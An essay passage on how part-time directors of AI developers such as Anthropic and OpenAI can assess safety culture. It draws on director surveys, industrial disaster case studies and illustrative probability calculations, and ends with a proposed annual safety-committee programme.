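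Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that could plausibly be due to automated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Anthropic clarified the definition in April and revised it in July. The July version made clear that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI tools were making progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic explained that it meant the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found this hard to define. A company can change a definition because it understands the subject better or because the old definition was about to become inconvenient. The directors approved these changes,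 so they were in a position to check whether the people who measure progress had asked for them.

Whether an estimate is too low is first a question of technical judgement, and most part-time directors could not tell whether METR or Anthropic had measured better. But they should already have the feedback that employees gave the drafters of the August report. If several employees made METR's point and the drafters ignored them, the problem is cultural. If the drafters answered with reasons, this was an ordinary scientific dispute. If nobody raised the point, either the evidence was unclear in August or the staff shared a blind spot.

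Anthropic let METR see sensitive data and publish an unwelcome conclusion, which counts in its favour. It also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. The board can read the redacted evidence and judge whether that reason applies to every redaction.

### The November statement and the delay to training

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main charge was that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl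 and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

The number of signatures is weak evidence of how Anthropic's staff behave, because most of the signatories had probably never seen the company make a launch decision. Their criticism is again about strategy. Anthropic's best answer to them is the argument it made for the February decision, that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

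Whether that answer is right depends on questions that no study of culture can settle, such as how closely rivals would follow and whether a leading company can use its position to make the others safer. Anthropic could have invited every employee to object in February, passed all the objections to the board, consulted the Trust and still made the same decision, which its critics would think just as reckless. An assessor could correctly report that people had spoken freely and leaders had listened, even if the company took a risk that it should not have taken.

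On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. These steps went further than Mowshowitz had expected a month earlier, when he read the share documents to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

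Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is a criticism of the delay as a strategy, but a delay with little practical effect could still show that a company puts safety before its schedule.

The delay has a different weakness as evidence about culture. Sharma suggests asking whether a delay could survive the chief executive's objection, but the chief executive, Amodei, announced this one himself. The delay shows that he was willing to slow down, but not that an evaluator with a bad test result could make him do so. The board would learn more from the history of the decision. The November delay would look less impressive if managers had refused a request from the safety team for extra time in September than if they had agreed to it within a week.

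Anthropic also pledged to admit embedded assessors before OpenAI did. Mowshowitz expects it to keep that promise, but for now the pledge is a stated value. OpenAI's pilots showed how much depends on the terms, so Anthropic's directors should ask whether all employees can talk to the assessors or only those on an approved list.

### What Anthropic's directors would still need

As a listed company, Anthropic will publish a great deal about its finances. Directors have to ask for most of the evidence about its safety culture themselves:

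| Evidence | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Staff survey results and response rates for each team | Whether the people who test models expect a failed test to delay a launch |
| Every report of a possible breach, with the company's response | Whether reporting a problem changes anything |
| Pay, ratings and assignments of people who reported openly, a year later | Punishment too mild for a formal complaint |
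| Concerns that staff raised only with a manager or in a company chat | How much the official channel misses |
| Every launch or training run that somebody asked to delay since 2024 | Whether anyone below the chief executive can cause a delay |

The last row should include requests that managers refused. If it listed only delays, a company that granted two requests out of 20 would look the same as one that granted two out of two.

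The directors could extend the yearly outside review of procedures to trace some of the reported concerns, and hear the reviewers' findings without managers present.

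## Whether part-time directors can judge culture better than technology

Even if directors at Anthropic or OpenAI saw every reported concern and every refused request for a delay, they would still have to interpret them. Directors are usually advised to judge the people and habits around a safety test instead of the test itself. This assumes that they understand organisations better than machine learning, which is probably true of most of them. But to judge how a company responded to a warning, a director sometimes has to know whether the response was right. Directors' own accounts also suggest that many know little about culture below the top of their companies.

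### What directors can see for themselves

Most directors have spent their careers managing people. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 U.S. Board Index* (2025) reports that S&P 500 companies appointed 374 new independent directors in 2025. As a group, they were older and more likely to have been chief executives or finance executives. A former chief executive has probably had a deputy hide a missed target and seen a meeting go quiet once the boss stated a preference. This experience stays useful longer than technical knowledge because frightened managers behave much as they did in 2015, while an AI developer may replace its main model twice in a year.

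Directors can understand much of the evidence about culture without knowing machine learning. In the invented case of the 1 June launch, dated messages show that the launch manager overruled a failed test and that nobody reran the test until July. Directors can also watch how executives respond when bad news comes up at board meetings. For example, when the head of safety reports a failed test, the chief executive may ask how serious the danger is, or may instead ask who decided to tell the board.

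Directors are less comfortable with the technology. The consultancy PwC surveyed more than 500 directors of public companies for its *2024 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (Garcia, DeNicola and Hall, 2024). Only half felt they received enough information about how their company was responding to the risks of AI, and the directors' greatest worry about AI was keeping pace with it. Most of these companies presumably use AI without developing it, so directors of an AI developer face harder questions.

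### Little time and staged visits

American directors still spend little time on each board. Independent directors now spend more than 300 hours a year on a board, up from less than 250 a decade ago (Sikora, 2025, *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*). That is about 37 eight-hour days. Most respondents in *Time Commitment*, by the recruitment firm Egon Zehnder, gave a similar figure of 20 to 40 days for a director, and 40 to 60 for a chair.

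Those hours have to cover strategy, accounts, pay and legal matters as well as culture. In Board Agenda's *Board Leadership in Corporate Culture* (2017), a survey of European directors, 40% said their board gave culture too little time or did not value it as a topic. Only one in five thought the amount of time was right.

Managers also control much of what directors read. Cooper, Lamm and Morrison (2024), in *Board oversight of culture*, asked company secretaries and in-house lawyers what their boards received. At large companies, 70% said the board or its committee saw staff turnover figures, and 52% said it saw the results of short surveys on ethics and compliance. At mid-sized companies, the shares were 43% and 27%. Only 57 people answered the question, so the percentages are rough.

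*C-Suite Weighs in on Board Effectiveness* (Morrison, 2026) reports on a survey of 524 American executives that PwC and The Conference Board, a business research group, conducted in the autumn of 2025. The most common answer to how managers could make the board more effective, given by 32%, was to be more open about key risks or internal challenges. Yet only 10% thought that a lack of the right information was hampering the board's decisions. One possible explanation is that boards receive plenty of information but not enough candour, in which case longer board papers would not help.

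Visits let directors see the company first-hand, but managers can stage them. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Getting to the heart of company culture* calls highly staged tours "governance tourism". A director quoted there recommends also visiting alone, because staff are often more open when the full board is absent.

Even an expert visitor can look at the wrong thing. In *Management Walk-Arounds*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins describes how two managers from BP and two from Transocean toured the Deepwater Horizon about seven hours before the blowout, partly to emphasise safety. All four had worked as drilling engineers or rig managers. Hopkins thinks they would almost certainly have recognised the signs that oil and gas were entering the well if they had been paying attention to them, but he argues that they were thinking about slips, trips and falls. A director without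 drilling experience would have been even less likely to notice the danger. At an AI developer, a director would learn much more from an hour in the meeting where people decide whether a test result matters than from a tour of the safety team's offices.

### What directors say they know

In a 2017 survey by the NACD, an American association of directors, 87% of directors said they had a good understanding of the tone at the top of their company. Only 35% said the same of the culture in the middle of the organisation, and 18% of the culture at its lower levels (Corporate Secretary, *Boards lack awareness of overall company culture, research suggests*, 2017).

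NACD (2017) also gave a figure of 50% for directors who understood culture among front-line staff. The answers printed in *Director and Company Culture Disconnect* explain the difference:

| Directors' rating of the board's understanding of front-line culture | Share |
|---|---|
| Very low | 16.5% |
| Low | 33.5% |
| Moderate | 32.1% |
| High | 13.8% |
| Very high | 4.1% |

The 18% is the sum of the last two rows, and the 50% also includes everyone who answered "moderate". A moderate understanding gives little support to a board that relies on culture because it cannot judge the technology. The evaluator who sees a test fail works at the level directors understand least.

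Many directors in the NACD survey did not use the obvious ways of learning more. Only 41% had confidential discussions with lower-level managers, 47% reviewed employee surveys on subjects such as ethics, and 48% visited operational sites. The survey is nine years old, and practice has probably improved. Garcia and colleagues found that directors were relying slightly less on gut feeling to judge culture and more on turnover figures and engagement surveys, which mostly measure climate rather than culture.

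Nevertheless, in a worldwide survey of 1,921 chief executives and directors, building or maintaining a healthy culture was among the issues respondents felt most confident of managing (Hanson, 2026, *2026 Confidence Monitor*). The two surveys asked different questions, and chief executives may well know their companies better than part-time directors do. But people can feel confident about managing a culture even if they have seen little of it.

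Directors are also more likely to learn of their mistakes about technology than about culture. A director who finds machine learning baffling knows to ask for help, and an engineer will probably correct one who misreads a test result in a meeting. But if a director mistakes frightened silence for contentment, nobody in the room has a reason to say so.

Specialists also find culture difficult to judge. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) argue that narrowing the study of culture to "safety culture" risks losing the rigour that makes the concept useful. De Nederlandsche Bank employs psychologists to study boards, and even they won't draw major conclusions from watching a single meeting.

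### When a director has to know whether the answer was right

*Unsafe at any AUC*, the 2026 paper on lessons for AI from past disasters, includes two cases that show how much a director can judge without technical knowledge. In the first, Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

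A director who knew nothing about financial models could have asked why the bank responded to a bad result by changing the model instead of its bonds. That question would have been enough to start an inquiry. But models are sometimes wrong and need correcting, so someone who understood the bank's deposits would have had to check the new assumptions.

The second case is harder for a lay director. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX had already performed successfully in a military tanker aircraft. The system on the MAX had key differences, which pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. Boeing's argument sounds good because it is specific and draws on real flights, and only someone who knew how the two versions differed could have seen that the evidence did not apply.

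The 1 June launch could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the engineers had repeated the cyberattack test beforehand and the model had passed. A director would see a quick response and a successful test. But if the engineers had used the same 50 requests to build the filter and to test it, the result would be weak evidence of how the model would handle requests from real attackers. A specialist could explain this to the board in five minutes, but a lay director might not think to ask.

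| Question about a failed test | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the result reach someone who could delay the launch? | A director, from dated messages |
| Did the person who decided have a stake in the launch date? | A director, from reporting lines and bonus terms |
| Did anyone repeat the test after the fix? | A director, from the test log |
| Did the second test measure the same danger? | A specialist |
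| Was the remaining risk acceptable? | A specialist estimates the risk, and the board decides whether to accept it |

Normalisation of deviance raises a similar problem, because a director who doesn't know the norm can't see a departure from it. If evaluators discard one test run in ten because the software crashed, an outsider cannot tell whether this is routine or alarming, and insiders may have stopped noticing it. The sociologist Susan Silbey (2009) explains in *Taming Prometheus* that people normally treat a new event as an example of something familiar, since they could not get through a working day otherwise. Her examples include an oil leak in the Guadalupe Dunes of California that lasted 38 years. The responsible agencies were organised to handle sudden spills and had no category for a slow one.

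Newcomers can help by asking why people discard the runs. But they will notice many oddities, most of them harmless, and will need help picking out the serious ones. Steven Maijoor of the Dutch central bank told Starling Insights that he had seen junior supervisors take a very strong line on what he considered minor issues or formalities. A board without technical advice could easily do the same.

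### Borrowing technical knowledge

One solution is to appoint a director with technical knowledge, as OpenAI's foundation did with Christiano. An expert director can challenge a misleading answer during the meeting. Most companies have been slow to make such appointments. Sikora found that the share of directors with technology skills had risen by only a few percentage points in recent years, and the boards in PwC's 2024 survey preferred financial, industry and operational experience to narrow specialities.

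Boards have some reason to prefer directors who are not technical experts. The average board of a listed American company has about ten members, and if one is an expert, the other nine may stop asking questions once that person has spoken. An expert in machine learning may know little about biological weapons. Someone who has worked at AI developers for years may also share the assumptions that a board needs to question.

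The board could instead hire an adviser for a few days a month to read test results and tell the safety committee which answers to doubt. The committee, not the chief executive, should choose and pay the adviser. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that a critic without independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions may give only the appearance of scrutiny. It also cites experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the group knew the dissent was a formality. These experiments suggest a board would do better to find someone who really disagrees, although the Dutch central bank recommends devil's advocates.

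An independent assessment can combine both kinds of expertise if the team includes a specialist in culture and somebody who has run safety tests.

The technical member could also get the board a second opinion. The team would take three safety concerns that the company considers resolved, remove the names, and send each concern and its answer to two outside specialists. If both found the answer adequate, the directors would have good reason to trust it. If the specialists disagreed, the directors would learn that the question was difficult and that the company should not have treated it as closed. The directors would still depend on experts, but they would find it much easier to compare two independent opinions than to form their own.

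### Silbey's objection to culture as a tool

Silbey doubts that a company can use culture as a tool for safety. References to safety culture in popular and academic writing more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, and she found three ideas of culture in this literature. Some writers treat culture as a set of attitudes that cause safe or unsafe behaviour. Others treat it as something managers can engineer with training, backup systems and a suitable organisation. Silbey prefers a third view, in which culture emerges from what people do every day, and nobody can fully control or predict its effects.

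She mainly objects that talk of safety culture hides differences in power and interest. Such talk often makes the lowest-ranking workers responsible for safety, although they have the least authority. These workers may know about a danger but fail to convince their superiors that they are credible. Managers and workers also gain and lose different things when a company slows down for safety. She draws on Scott Sagan, who found in his study of American nuclear weapons that rivalry between military groups and fear of publicity kept near misses secret, so officers did not learn from them.

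*Unsafe at any AUC* applies her argument to AI and takes its objection to installing culture from her. It adds that an employee's warning changes the outcome only if the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive, "rather than relitigating the issue each time".

Silbey's argument is another reason to distrust a single culture score for a whole company, since an AI developer's sales staff and safety evaluators may want different things. It also supports giving safety staff their own route to the directors, because she thinks competing centres of power can make a technology safer.

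She goes too far, however, if she means that managers cannot deliberately make an organisation safer. Her own article describes Diane Vaughan's comparison of NASA with American air traffic control. Controllers, unlike NASA, routinely and openly discussed even minor mishaps, which made them more alert to error. A company could adopt that routine, but it could not be certain of the result, so the board would have to keep checking whether it was working.

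### Hopkins's argument that structure creates culture

Hopkins also dislikes the term safety culture and says he would ban it if he could, but he is more optimistic about changing behaviour. In his talk *The use and abuse of culture*, Hopkins (2018) defines culture as "the way we do things around here". He prefers to look at a group's practices because managers can see and change them, while values are hard to observe and harder to alter. He argues that when practices change, values tend to follow, as they did after governments made seat belts compulsory.

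His best example is the punctuality of Australian trains. Supervisors monitored every driver, questioned those who arrived late and sometimes fined or suspended them. Top managers received punctuality figures twice a day. Drivers learned to value running on time without a campaign about its importance, because the company had built a large organisation to enforce it. An inquiry into a crash at Glenbrook in New South Wales found that a driver had been speeding to catch up.

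BP provides the opposite example. A few months before the explosion at its Texas City refinery, the company ran workshops there to teach staff to notice weak signals of danger. Staff became good at this and began to send in reports. But BP had provided no extra resources to deal with them, so nothing happened, and the staff soon became disillusioned. A survey taken just after the workshops would probably have produced excellent scores.

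According to its publisher's description, Hopkins's 2019 book *Organising for Safety* argues that decentralised companies let production and profit take precedence over safety, while central control of risk encourages better practice. *Culture follows structure*, by England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, similarly argues that when staff keep quiet, their silence reflects the system they work in, not their character.

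At an AI developer, part-time directors could examine the structure by starting with four questions:

- Who sets the pay of the head of safety?
- Who can stop a launch without asking permission?
- How much money and computing power does the safety team control?
- How often do top managers see figures on launch dates, and how often do they see figures on unresolved test failures?

The last question applies the railway example directly. If executives receive revenue figures every day but a list of failed tests only every quarter, employees will conclude that revenue matters more.

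Structure alone isn't enough, as the board committees at Boeing and Commonwealth Bank showed. Hopkins himself says that structures reflect the priorities of top leaders, who respond to regulators, shareholders and public opinion. A chief executive who resents a new reporting line may therefore find a way around it.

He also tells a story about Shell, which was having a large vessel built in a Korean shipyard with a high death rate. Shell's contract required the immediate dismissal of the senior manager of any area where somebody died. He says behaviour changed at once after the first dismissal, but he gives no figures. Such a rule would also give managers a strong reason to hide injuries and near misses.

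### How much a good result should reassure a board

A good survey result, like the letter from OpenAI's staff, is weak evidence of a good culture if a company with a poor culture would often produce it too. If 300 of 1,000 companies have a poor safety culture, a director who knows nothing else about one of them should put the chance that its culture is poor at 30%.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 companies have a sound safety culture and 300 have a poor one. A staff survey gives good results at 90% of the sound companies, but also at 60% of the poor ones, because frightened staff give safe answers. That makes 630 sound companies and 180 poor ones with good results. A good result therefore lowers a director's estimate of the chance that a company has a poor culture only from 30% to 22% (180 ÷ 810).

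Now suppose an assessor traces a concern at each company, and 85% of the 700 sound companies pass but only 25% of the 300 poor ones do, because it is harder to invent a trail of dated decisions than to get a good score. Then 595 sound companies and 75 poor ones pass, so the chance that a company that passes has a poor culture is 75 ÷ (75 + 595), or 11%.

| Evidence | Sound companies | Poor companies | Chance of a poor culture afterwards |
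|---|---|---|---|
| Good survey result | 90% | 60% | 22% |
| Bad survey result | 10% | 40% | 63% |
| Traced concern passes | 85% | 25% | 11% |
| Traced concern fails | 15% | 75% | 68% |

If the two tests were independent, a company that passed both would have an 8% chance of a poor culture. The true figure would be higher because the tests would rarely be independent. Managers who coach staff before a survey may also tidy up their records.

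These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI developers, but they help to show the value of technical knowledge. Suppose the assessor cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible one, so that 60% of the companies with poor cultures pass the tracing test. The chance of a poor culture after a pass would then be 180 ÷ (180 + 595), or 23%, so tracing a concern would reassure the board no more than the survey did.

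### A year's work for a safety committee

The programme below combines methods from several industries. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It assumes a committee of four part-time directors, with outsiders doing most of the investigating. The hours are rough estimates for each member, including preparation.

| When | Activity | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| January | Agree how the company will respond to specific warning signs | 6 |
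| Every quarter | Meet safety staff without their managers | 12 |
| March and September | Review five traced concerns | 15 |
| May | Examine survey results for each team | 6 |
| June and December | Review exit interviews and hold some in person | 6 |
| October and November | Commission and discuss one independent assessment | 10 |
| **Total** | | **55** |

The committee agrees its responses in advance because people can explain away almost any bad result after seeing it. It could decide in January that a failed test cancels the launch date until someone outside the launch team has repeated the test. Under that rule, the 1 June date in the invented case would have lapsed on 20 May without anyone having to argue for a delay. The committee could also decide to commission interviews within a month if fewer than half of the safety team expect a failed test to delay a launch. If managers refuse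 an assessor's request, the committee's chair should hear about it within a week.

The committee should choose whom it meets each quarter and include junior evaluators. It could ask them which test result worries them most and what they have stopped reporting because nothing happens. The directors should not take a complaint straight to the chief executive in a form that identifies who made it.

An outsider would trace the five concerns, and the committee's technical adviser would check whether the answers were right. Committee members would spend about three hours on each case. The outsider would also interview everyone who leaves the safety team, and directors would speak to the most senior leavers. The independent assessors would interview the directors too, since the board may be part of the problem. They would give the committee their full report.

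The 55 hours are about 18% of the 300 that an American director typically gives to a board. The committee's chair might need another 25 hours to organise the work, for a total of 245 across all four members. Outsiders would work about 420 hours, counting 30 hours for each traced concern, six person-weeks for the assessment and 30 hours for the exit interviews. The adviser's time would be extra.

The committee would still have to review the models themselves on top of this work. The company might therefore need to pay committee members for more days and limit how many other boards they join. Morrison reports that nearly half of the executives in PwC's 2025 survey thought directors with too many other seats made their board less effective.

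A committee whose members have only 18 hours each could agree on its responses in advance, meet safety staff twice and review two traced concerns. It should still keep the technical adviser, because misjudging one concern matters more when there are so few.
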